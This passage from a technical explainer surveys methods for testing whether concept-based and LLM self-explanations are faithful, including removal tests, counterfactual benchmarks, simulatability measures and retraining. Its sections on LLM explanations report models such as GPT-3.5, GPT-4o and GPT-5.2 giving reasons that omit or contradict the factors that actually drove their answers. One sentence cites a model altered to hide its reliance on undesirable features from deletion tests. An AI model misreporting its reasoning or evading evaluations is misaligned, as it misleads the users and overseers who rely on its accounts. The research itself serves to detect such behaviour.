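The estimated order of two concepts is guaranteed to be correct if the average outputs after perfect interventions on them differ by more than 2ε. Let y₁ and y₂ be these averages, with y₁ the larger. The estimate of y₁ is at least y₁ − ε and the estimate of y₂ is at most y₂ + ε, so the estimated difference is at least (y₁ − y₂) − 2ε. For effects of 0.30 and 0.22 on a probability, ε must be below 0.04 to guarantee the correct order.

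The same calculation works for any way of editing a signal, including a band-stop filter. But the tester usually can't measure ε on real recordings, because that requires the output for a perfect edit. The theorem gives the accuracy the edits need, but it doesn't prove that TimeSAE's edits are that accurate.

The learned concepts also have no names at first. Oublal and colleagues name them by training a classifier to distinguish the activations of examples that contain a named concept from those of random examples. As with TCAV, the result may represent something that merely accompanies the named concept.

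The TimeSAE paper evaluates its method with a kind of removal test. The test switches off the concepts that an explanation marked as relevant, decodes the signal and calculates the squared change in the model's output. Among 11 methods, TimeSAE had the largest change on three of five datasets and the second largest on the other two. Methods that remove more of the signal tend to score higher, and the score includes any change caused by reconstructing the signal. It also doesn't measure whether the concepts are in the right order.

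### Human-written counterfactuals: CEBaB

To measure how often explanation methods rank concepts correctly, researchers need reference effects they can trust. In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) obtained these for text by paying crowdworkers to write counterfactuals. The workers edited 2,299 restaurant reviews, changing one concept (food, service, ambiance or noise) in each edit. The originals and edits totaled 15,089 texts, and five people rated each text from one to five stars.

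The edits included replacements and removals. For a review that praised the lobster, one worker might call the lobster terrible, and another might leave out the food. The difference between a model's outputs for the original and the edited review was the reference effect for that review.

Abraham and colleagues compared several explanation methods, including TCAV, with a simple baseline. The baseline replaced the edited review with a different real review that had the same combination of concepts. Most of the methods did not outperform the baseline.

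Gat and colleagues later obtained strong results on CEBaB by asking a large language model (LLM) to write the counterfactuals. People and LLMs both tend to edit text by changing as few words as possible, so an LLM can score well by imitating the human edits, even if those edits are poor estimates of how the review would have read if the meal had been different.

### Counterfactuals from a known causal model: LIBERTy

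In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) generate the original texts themselves to avoid relying on human edits. They first write equations that determine how concepts such as age, education and work experience influence one another, with some random variation. The LLM GPT-4o then turns the resulting values into a text, following a template and a description of the text's writer.

To make a counterfactual, the researchers change one concept, recalculate any concepts that depend on it, and have GPT-4o rewrite the text. They keep the random variation, template and author the same and run GPT-4o without randomness, so any difference in the new text comes from that change.

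They created three datasets of this kind:

| Task | Type of text | Pairs of original and counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Predict whether a nurse will experience workplace violence | Interviews | 1,317 |
| Identify a disease | Posts on a medical forum | 932 |
| Rate a job applicant | Personal statements | 998 |

They tested eight explanation methods on five language models. Their order-faithfulness score takes two concept changes to the same text and checks, for each possible class, whether the explanation puts their effects in the right order. It is the share of correct answers, so a random explanation would score about 0.5 if there were no ties. These are the results for five of the methods:

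| Method | Order-faithfulness | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Find a similar text with the changed concept, using a network trained on the task | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Find a text with similar predicted concepts | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Find a similar text, using a general-purpose measure of similarity | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Ask an LLM to edit the text | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Erase the concept from the model's activations (disease data only) | 0.46 | 0.65 |

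The LLM edits had done very well on CEBaB, but here they ranked effects no better than chance. The LLM was allowed to change concepts that depended on the target, but it had to guess how they would change. The matching methods had an advantage here because they chose from texts produced by the same equations as the reference counterfactuals.

Even the best method made mistakes at the top of the ranking. Toker and colleagues show the three concepts it ranked highest for each of three combinations of dataset and model. It found the correct three in one case, but in the wrong order, and missed one in each of the other two. For example, it listed age instead of race for GPT-4o's ratings of job applicants.

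These reference effects differ slightly from what a removal test measures. In the job data, changing an applicant's gender can also change their education and work experience, and the reference effect includes the consequences of all these changes. A removal test holds education and experience fixed, so it could rank gender much lower without either ranking being wrong. An explanation should make clear which kind of effect it describes.

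Toker and colleagues also used the data to examine the models directly. They conclude that GPT-4o is less sensitive to demographic concepts, probably because of its later training. Most of their figures fit this conclusion, but on the workplace-violence data GPT-4o was more sensitive to race than any of the other four models. Its score was 0.724, compared with the effect of 0.484 built into the equations.

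For time series, a tester can similarly get exact reference effects by generating signals from a formula, as with the invented signal. A method that ranks the concepts wrongly on such simple signals probably shouldn't be trusted on real recordings, though a method that ranks them correctly may still fail on complicated signals.

### Comparing a language model's explanation with its behaviour

When language models explain their own answers, their explanations often mention some concepts much more than others, which implies a ranking. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it again preferred the woman, in 70% of trials. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

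Their method compares two numbers for each concept in a question:

- The causal effect is how much the model's distribution of answers changes when another LLM edits the concept. They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.
- The explanation-implied effect is the share of the model's explanations that treat the concept as a reason for the answer.

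The faithfulness score is the Pearson correlation between these numbers across the concepts in a question. Unlike a rank correlation, it depends on the sizes of the effects. For the four oscillations, the score is only 0.55, because the explanation greatly understates the importance of the 32 Hz wave.

They tested three models on 30 questions about social bias and 30 medical questions, with 50 answers to each version of a question. The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals:

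| Model | Social bias | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals are too wide to show which model was the most faithful, but the results for individual concepts are more informative. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale, and asked which was incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this could not be determined, explaining that the men's actions were ambiguous. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, it frequently chose the man who had asked for help. The references to wealth had therefore contributed to its original answers, but they were absent from its explanations as a reason.

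Matton and colleagues calculate the correlation within each question before combining the results, because pooling all the concepts can hide errors. Suppose the two concepts in one question have effects of 0.1 and 0.2, and the explanations mention them at rates of 0.2 and 0.1. In another question, the effects are 0.8 and 0.9 and the rates are 0.9 and 0.8. The explanations rank the concepts in the wrong order in both questions, so each correlation is −1, but the correlation across all four concepts is 0.96. A tester who pools oscillations from different recordings could miss errors in the same way.

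### When the model can infer a removed concept

One of the medical questions described a 19-year-old woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. It stated that she was anorexic, and also that she called herself fat and refused hospital meals. Every explanation from all three models mentioned the eating disorder, but removing the statement that she was anorexic had almost no effect on their answers (0.04 or less).

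This could mean that the explanations were unfaithful, but Matton and colleagues suspect that the models inferred the eating disorder from the rest of the description after the edit deleted the word. They warn that this can happen whenever concepts are correlated. If an edit removes a person's race, for example, a model may still infer it from the person's name.

Replacing a concept instead of removing it may avoid the problem. If the edited text states a different race, the model can use that value and is less likely to infer one from the name. However, the name may now suggest a different race from the stated one, and the new value may have its own effect, as the 12 Hz wave did in the earlier swap example. For the medical questions, Matton and colleagues used only removal because they could not easily judge what a small change in a clinical measurement would mean.

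Removal can also fail simply because the LLM makes a mistake in the edit. In one edit meant to hide a patient's gender, the LLM deleted the word "man" but left "he" and "his" in the text. When Matton and colleagues checked 50 edits from each set of questions, they found errors in 6% of the social-bias edits and 10% of the medical ones.

An oscillation can leave traces in its harmonics or in neighbouring EEG channels. If removing it has little effect on the classifier's output, the tester can remove these traces as well, or replace the oscillation with one of a different frequency. If the output changes only after one of these edits, the classifier may have been recovering the concept from what remained. The tester should still compare each edit with suitable controls.

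### Removing whatever the explanation leaves out

Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, use removal to change a model's answer so that it fits the explanation better. Their method, published in September 2026, works as follows:

1. Ask the model a question and collect its answer and explanation.
2. Have another LLM list the concepts in the question and identify those that the explanation does not credit.
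3. Delete the uncredited concepts from the question.
4. Ask the shortened question in a new conversation, and return the new answer and explanation.

In the nursing example, the explanation doesn't mention gender, so the model must choose again without being told either candidate's gender. The method needs no access to the model's internals.

They first tested it on multiple-choice questions that included a hint from the user, such as a remark in favour of one option. They used questions where the hint had changed the model's answer. For two open-weight models, the correlation between the concepts' effects and how often the explanations credited them rose sharply:

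| Model | No treatment | Instruction to ignore the hint | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.274 | 0.475 | 0.873 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.335 | 0.574 | 0.924 |

These correlations pool concepts from different questions, which Matton and colleagues had warned against. Each question contained only two concepts, the factual question and the hint, so a correlation within each question would have been uninformative. The improvement is still believable, because after the removal most hints had almost no effect and rarely appeared in the explanations as reasons for the answer.

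The gains were smaller on 100 social-bias questions. The correlation rose from 0.780 to 0.786 for Qwen3.5-9B, from 0.733 to 0.803 for Qwen3.5-27B, and from 0.622 to 0.819 for Gemma. The intervals overlapped in every case. Qwen3.5-9B attributed its answer to different concepts each time it answered the same question, so the method removed different concepts on each run.

The method can prevent a concept from influencing an answer unnoticed, but it doesn't address concepts that the explanation credits and the model doesn't use. It also treats the concepts as independent, so a model may still infer a deleted concept from the rest of the text. The new answer may be more faithful to its explanation, but the original explanation is still unfaithful to the original answer, so someone who wants to know why a model rejected a job application last week still needs to test that decision.

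### Testing whether an explanation helps people predict the model

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) object to tests that change only one concept at a time, because these can miss cases where a model's answer depends on a combination of concepts. They also found that the editing method of Matton and colleagues produced medically inconsistent cases when applied to descriptions of breast-cancer patients.

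They propose a different test, on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with similar inputs. An LLM plays the observer. It sees a question, the model's answer and a related question, and predicts the model's answer to the related question, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the normalized simulatability gain:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

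If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it adds 9 of the 30 percentage points still available, so the gain is 30%. A negative gain means the explanation misled the observer.

The related questions come from real data instead of edits. Mayne and colleagues used seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. They paired each case with another that differed in one or two features, which gave 7,000 pairs. They tested 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Five models acted as observers, some of which were also among the 18.

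The explanations helped for every model, with average gains between 11% and 37%. The gain was lowest for the moral dilemmas, at 6%, and highest for diabetes, at 43%. The gains were below 100% partly because the models didn't always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, the measured gain was 36%, but even an observer who knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have reached only 78%.

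These results suggest that the explanations contain useful information, but much of it may not be specific to the model. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. These substitutes produced gains of 28% to 33%, only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points less than the gains from the models' own explanations. The difference suggests that models have some knowledge of their own decisions.

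Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a vehicle continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and gave a preference for not intervening as the reason. When only the genders were swapped, it chose to swerve, contradicting that explanation.

Luo and colleagues also used this measure to check their removal method. On the questions with hints, the gain rose from −8% to 21% for Qwen3.5-9B and from −19% to 13% for Gemma, so explanations that had misled the observer became somewhat helpful.

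A prediction test cannot replace removal when concepts usually occur together. If a classifier relies only on the 32 Hz wave, as in the earlier example, an explanation that cites the accompanying 10 Hz wave will help an observer predict the output for most natural recordings. To expose the error, the tester must find recordings in which the waves occur separately or create them by removing one wave at a time. To look for combinations as well, the tester can remove the concepts in pairs, which adds six edits per signal when there are four oscillations.

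## What a changed or unchanged output shows

Suppose the tester removes the 10 Hz oscillation and the output changes from "flagged" to "normal". The conclusion that the classifier flagged the signal because of the oscillation rests on four premises:

1. The operational definition matches what readers understand by "10 Hz oscillation".
2. The edit removed everything that meets the definition.
3. The edit changed nothing else that the classifier responds to.
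4. The output changed more than it did after the control edits.

If all four are true, this classifier's output for this signal depends on the oscillation.

### When a premise fails

A false premise affects a changed output and an unchanged one differently:

| What went wrong | If the output changed | If the output stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| The definition doesn't match the name | The classifier depends on something, such as power in a band, that may not be an oscillation | The classifier may use an oscillation that the definition misses |
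| Part of the concept remained | The classifier depends on the part that the edit removed | The remainder may be enough for the classifier |
| Something else changed too | The side effect may have caused the change | The side effect may have cancelled the effect of the removal |

Incomplete removal is therefore mainly a problem when the output stays the same. If the fourth premise fails because the controls changed the output just as much, the explanation may still be true, since a classifier that uses the 10 Hz and 32 Hz waves equally would respond equally to the removal of either. The result then shows that the classifier is sensitive to the concept, but not that it is more sensitive to the concept than to the controls.

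*CodeBrain* (2025), which presents a foundation model for EEG, draws a stronger conclusion than its evidence supports. It reports masking one frequency band at a time when testing emotion recognition. Masking delta, theta or alpha each brought performance close to chance. Without alpha, balanced accuracy was 0.206, where guessing among the dataset's five emotions gives 0.2. The paper concludes that emotional states are encoded mainly in slow and mid-range oscillations. But a frequency band also contains non-oscillatory activity and, as with the seizure detector, the most damaging edits probably also removed the most power. Even without these problems, the result would show what the network uses, not how brains encode emotion.

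An unchanged output is evidence that a classifier doesn't use the removed concept only if the test could have detected an effect. *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* tested simple classifiers that used the foundation models' features. Removing the periodic peaks, which reflect oscillations, from the spectrum changed the classifiers' accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points. Removing the aperiodic background lowered their accuracy at identifying people by up to 18.9 points, so the test could detect an effect on that task. On the sleep-deprivation task, however, the classifiers started at only about 55% accuracy, close to guessing. They had little accuracy to lose, so the unchanged result there is almost no evidence about whether they used oscillations.

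### Three small classifiers

Even when every premise is true, the result depends on how the classifier combines concepts. Consider signals that may contain an oscillation, a spike, both or neither, and three classifiers:

- The OR classifier flags a signal that contains an oscillation or a spike.
- The AND classifier flags a signal only if it contains both.
- The NOT classifier flags a signal if it contains no oscillation, and ignores spikes.

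| Signal | OR | AND | NOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillation and spike | Flagged | Flagged | Normal |
| Spike only | Flagged | Normal | Flagged |
| Oscillation only | Flagged | Normal | Normal |
| Neither | Normal | Normal | Flagged |

When a signal contains both a spike and an oscillation, removing the oscillation doesn't change the output of an OR classifier, which flags signals with either pattern. The classifier does use oscillations, but the spike is enough to trigger the flag, so the oscillation is sufficient but not necessary on this input. An AND classifier flags only signals with both patterns, so removing either one changes the output. Each pattern is then necessary, and neither is sufficient.

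The effects of removing patterns one at a time can't be read as shares of the output. If "flagged" counts as 1 and "normal" as 0, removing either pattern alone lowers the AND classifier's score by 1, for a total of 2, but removing both together also lowers it by only 1. For the OR classifier, removing either pattern alone doesn't change the score, but removing both lowers it by 1.

With the NOT classifier, removing the oscillation raises the score for "flagged" from 0 to 1. The original output was "normal" because the oscillation was present. A tester who counted only drops in the "flagged" score would miss that the classifier uses the oscillation.

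If the NOT classifier flags a signal, the correct explanation is that the signal has no oscillation. There is no oscillation to remove, so a tester has to check this by adding one. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) calls a present characteristic a necessary reason if its absence would change the decision, and an absent characteristic a sufficient reason if its presence would change the decision. For example, an income of $35,000 is a sufficient reason if having it would have got a refused applicant the loan. "Sufficient" here means enough to change the decision, whereas in the OR example it means enough to preserve it.

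A classifier can also rely on a concept in general without needing it on a particular input. Suppose the OR classifier flags 100 recordings, of which 80 contain both a spike and an oscillation and 20 contain only an oscillation. Removing the oscillation changes the output for those 20. If every recording with an oscillation also had a spike, removing the oscillation would change no outputs, even though the classifier is the same. To detect that the classifier uses oscillations, the tester needs recordings that contain an oscillation but no spike, or must create them by removing the spikes first.

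### Joint removal and insertion

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates the OR problem with an example of what philosophers call overdetermination. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment, and it shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause. Mueller recommends both removing a suspected cause where it is present and adding it where it is absent.

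The OR classifier's output changes only when both patterns are removed, so the tester has to remove them together. The tester also has to compare the result with removing each pattern alone, because removing both would also change the output of a classifier that uses only spikes.

Inserting a pattern also helps distinguish the classifiers. Adding an oscillation to a signal with neither pattern makes the OR classifier flag the signal but doesn't change the AND classifier's output. If the signal already has a spike, adding an oscillation makes the AND classifier flag it.

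Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, turns these comparisons into arithmetic. The method runs a model on the intact input, the input without one feature, that feature alone against a background example, and the background by itself. It calculates:

- the in-context effect, b = intact − feature removed
- the standalone effect, a = feature alone − background
- the effect of everything else, c = feature removed − background
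- the interaction, d = b − a

For the oscillation, with a signal that has both patterns and a background that has neither, the results are:

| Classifier | b | a | c | d | Oh's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | Redundant |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Amplified |
| NOT | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | Standalone |

An interaction of −1 also arises when the AND classifier receives a signal with only an oscillation and the background has only a spike. Then b is 0, a is 1 and d is −1, as in the OR row, but c is now 0 because nothing in the signal substitutes for the oscillation. The oscillation has no effect because the spike is missing, which Oh calls gating. In Oh's experiments, interaction values alone never distinguished redundancy from gating, while the labels identified them correctly in 74% to 76% of cases. Oh used tabular data and replaced each feature with values from other rows.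 For signals, the tester would need suitable background recordings and a clean way to insert the concept.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sufficiency*, define similar quantities as probabilities for time series. Their probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the chosen segments changes the prediction, given that keeping only those segments preserves it:

PN = P(prediction changes when the segments are replaced | prediction survives when only they are kept)

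Under this definition, PN has no value for the AND classifier, even though removing the oscillation always changes the output. PN is defined only when the oscillation alone preserves the output, which never happens in this classifier. For the OR classifier, PN is 0. In both classifiers, the joint probability that the segments are necessary and sufficient is 0 for the oscillation and 1 for the oscillation and spike together. Reporting the outputs for all four signals is better than reporting any one of these numbers.

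Their ECG example also needs the extra assumption that the rest of the recording affects the output. They suppose that either of two abnormal segments, ST elevation or ST depression, is enough alone to preserve a classifier's heart attack prediction, but that only masking the elevation changes it. If the classifier used only these two segments, masking the elevation would not change the prediction, because the depression would remain.

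Real networks give graded scores, and Mueller acknowledges that several causes in a network usually add up instead of being truly redundant. Take a smooth version of the OR classifier whose logit difference is

6 × (oscillation + spike) − 3

where each pattern counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. The logit difference is 9 with both patterns, 3 with one and −3 with neither, and the probabilities of "flagged" are 0.9999, 0.953 and 0.047. Removing only the oscillation lowers the probability by 0.047 and doesn't flip the class, but it lowers the logit difference by 6. Removing the spike as well lowers it by another 6. The two patterns look redundant in the probabilities but simply add up in the logits.

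Each added concept doubles the number of combinations, so four concepts give 16 versions of each signal and ten give 1,024. As a compromise, Mueller suggests greedy searches, which build up a set of causes step by step. In a removal test, the tester can start with concepts that often occur together, since they are most likely to substitute for each other.

### The same outputs from different computations

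At least three computations would give the OR classifier's outputs in the table. The classifier could add the strengths of the two patterns and flag the input if the total is at least 1. It could use only the stronger pattern and flag the input if that pattern's strength is at least 1. Or it could look for an oscillation first and check for a spike only if it finds none. Mueller calls this last computation preemption, and cites examples inside language models, where one component takes over after researchers disable another.

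Finer edits can rule out some possibilities. If the tester halves both patterns, their strengths still add up to 1, but neither is stronger than 0.5. The classifier that adds the strengths therefore flags the signal, and the one that uses only the stronger pattern does not. But for any limited set of edits, many different computations will give the same outputs. A removal test can therefore show that an output depends on a concept without showing how the network calculates that output.

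Experiments inside a network can also give a different result from removing the concept from the input. In an example Mueller takes from philosophy, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. Ducking depended on the boulder and survival depended on ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, an oscillation may activate a unit that affects the output, yet removing the oscillation may leave the output unchanged because its other effects in the network cancel the unit's effect.

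### Checking concepts inside the network

In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (CVPR 2026), Kumar and Ahuja measure faithfulness without editing the input. They evaluate methods that automatically find concept vectors in a network and assign each vector an importance for each class. They argue that if the explanation is faithful, a simple calculation based on these concepts should reproduce the network's outputs.

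Their measure, SURF, uses a surrogate, a stand-in for part of the network. It operates on the last layer, which calculates each class's logit as a weighted sum. The surrogate does the same with the concepts:

predicted logit for class i = Σₖ αᵢₖ cᵢₖ

where cᵢₖ is how strongly concept k is present in the network's representation of the image and αᵢₖ is its importance for class i. SURF compares the predicted logits and probabilities with the network's own. The probability error is half the sum of the absolute differences, averaged over images. If the network gives two classes 0.9 and 0.1 and the surrogate gives 0.6 and 0.4, the error is 0.3.

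Kumar and Ahuja checked SURF and two older surrogates on explanations of known quality. The perfect explanation used the last layer's actual weights. They then replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally the concepts too. These are the probability errors:

| Explanation | SURF | ICE's surrogate | ConceptSHAP's surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| Random importances | 0.862 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
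| Random importances and concepts | 0.883 | 0.882 | 0.125 |

ICE's surrogate ignores the concept importances, so it can't detect errors in them. ConceptSHAP's surrogate trains an extra network to fit the outputs, and it scored best when given a random explanation. SURF's surrogate was guaranteed a perfect score in the first row because its formula has the same form as the layer it copies. Only the other rows test it.

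*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* applied SURF to seven methods, with five concepts per class, on a network that sorts photographs into 101 categories. The errors ranged from 0.195 for a sparse autoencoder to 0.932, and the paper concluded that none of the methods was faithful. A method could match the network's top class and still get the other outputs badly wrong. ICE, for example, matched the top class in 98.9% of images but had a probability error of 0.628. On two other networks, the lowest errors were 0.567 and 0.226.

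Kumar and Ahuja consider deletion tests unreliable because deletion can have side effects and produce unrealistic inputs. They also cite an attack in which researchers changed a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide its dependence on undesirable features. Many of the deletion tests they criticise set pixels or concepts to a constant. A written definition, checks on the edited signal and control edits address part of the criticism, but they wouldn't reliably expose a model built to evade the test.

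SURF and a removal test can disagree because they test different claims. Suppose a concept vector is labeled "10 Hz" but responds to a 32 Hz wave that occurs alongside the 10 Hz wave. The surrogate could still reproduce the network's scores exactly, because the calculation doesn't use the label. Removing the 10 Hz wave would leave the output unchanged, which would show that the label is wrong.

The opposite can happen when an explanation names the 10 Hz wave but omits several other patterns that the network uses. The surrogate will then reproduce the scores badly, but removing the 10 Hz wave could still change the output far more than the controls do, which would support the claim about that wave. SURF is also limited to the last layer and requires access to the network's internals, whereas a removal test can treat the whole network as a black box.

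### Removing a concept and retraining

Another approach is to remove information from the training data as well and train a new model. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known version, ROAR (remove and retrain), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced the pixels an explanation ranked highest with the average colour, in both training and test images. They trained five networks from scratch on the modified images and measured how far accuracy fell.

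Their main argument for retraining is that it avoids testing a network on inputs unlike its training data. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The original network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but networks trained on the altered images reached 63.53%. Most of the original network's drop in accuracy therefore came from the unfamiliarity of the altered images rather than from lost information.

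Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, make a similar argument for data in tables (this is Giles Hooker, not Sara Hooker of the ROAR paper). Many tests shuffle one feature between examples and measure the loss in accuracy. If the data include sex and pregnancy, shuffling either one will produce pregnant men, and the measured loss will depend on how the model extrapolates to them. Hooker and Mentch therefore recommend training a new model without the feature, or shuffling it only in ways that fit the other features. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, develop restricted alternatives that reduce or eliminate extrapolation.

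But retraining instead tests whether a model can learn the task from what remains. *GANMEX* (2020) makes this point about ROAR, describing it as more an indicator of the key features in a dataset than a measurement of one model. In the earlier example, removing the 32 Hz wave changes the output of the network that uses only that wave, but a network retrained without it can learn to use the accompanying 10 Hz wave and may be just as accurate. Someone who saw only the retrained network might wrongly conclude that the 32 Hz wave was unimportant to the original.

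An experiment that Hooker and colleagues offer in favour of ROAR illustrates the difference. They generated data with 16 features that all shared the same random noise, 4 of which also carried information about the class, and removed the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which they treat as a failure of the test. With retraining, accuracy stayed the same until they began removing the informative features. But a linear model can use the 12 features to estimate the shared noise and subtract it from the other 4. The original model relied on the 12 features, so the fall in its accuracy was evidence about that model. The retrained models kept their accuracy because they could cancel the noise using the features that were left.

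The retrained score can also depend on the shape of the edit. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, networks retrained on bird photographs with 90% of the pixels removed reached 62% accuracy when the missing pixels were scattered at random, but only 5% when they formed a single random rectangle. Neither edit used any information about a model. When the missing pixels are scattered, the remaining ones can still indicate what was next to them, whereas a large rectangle removes whole parts of the bird.

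*Graph Learning for Cross-Subject, Cross-Population EEG Emotion Decoding* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar redundancy between frequency bands. Using seven bands, the network distinguished positive from negative emotions with an accuracy of 0.928. Retraining it without any one band changed the accuracy by between −0.9 and +0.2 percentage points, while retraining it on alpha alone gave 0.880. Alpha was therefore nearly sufficient for learning the task but not necessary, and the original network might still have depended on it heavily. Each input was a band's share of the total power, and the seven shares add up to 1, so a network given six can calculate the seventh unless the researchers recalculated the shares after leaving a band out.

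Beer, Eini-Porat and colleagues (2020), in *Using deep networks for scientific discovery in physiological signals*, removed information from what a network learns instead of from its input. They trained networks with a penalty that pushed the internal representation to be statistically independent of chosen features, such as the timing of heartbeats. They then tested how well a separate classifier could predict the correct label from that representation alone:

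| Task | Features excluded from the representation | Accuracy from the representation |
|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation, from ECG | None | 94% |
| Atrial fibrillation, from ECG | Heartbeat timing | 57% |
| Atrial fibrillation, from ECG | P wave | 58% |
| Atrial fibrillation, from ECG | Both | 52% |
| REM or other sleep, from EEG | None | 90.5% |
| REM or other sleep, from EEG | Power in four frequency bands | 90.3% |

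The penalty partly forces the ECG results, which Beer and colleagues take as evidence that networks mostly rediscover features doctors already know. Heartbeat timing alone predicts atrial fibrillation with 93.9% accuracy, so a representation that is independent of timing must also be nearly independent of the diagnosis. P-wave features alone reached 87.3%, but when a network had to avoid only timing and was free to use the P wave, its representation allowed just 57% accuracy. Beer and colleagues attribute the fall to the strong correlation between timing and P-wave features.

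Band power was a weaker predictor of sleep stage, with 69.5% accuracy alone, so the penalty left the network more information to use. The EEG result shows that a network can learn to recognise REM sleep almost as well without representing band power. A separate network could predict the band values fairly well (R² = 0.72) from the representation of the network trained without the penalty, but whether that network used band power to recognise REM sleep is unknown. To find out, a tester would have to change the band power in the recordings and run the same network on them without retraining it.
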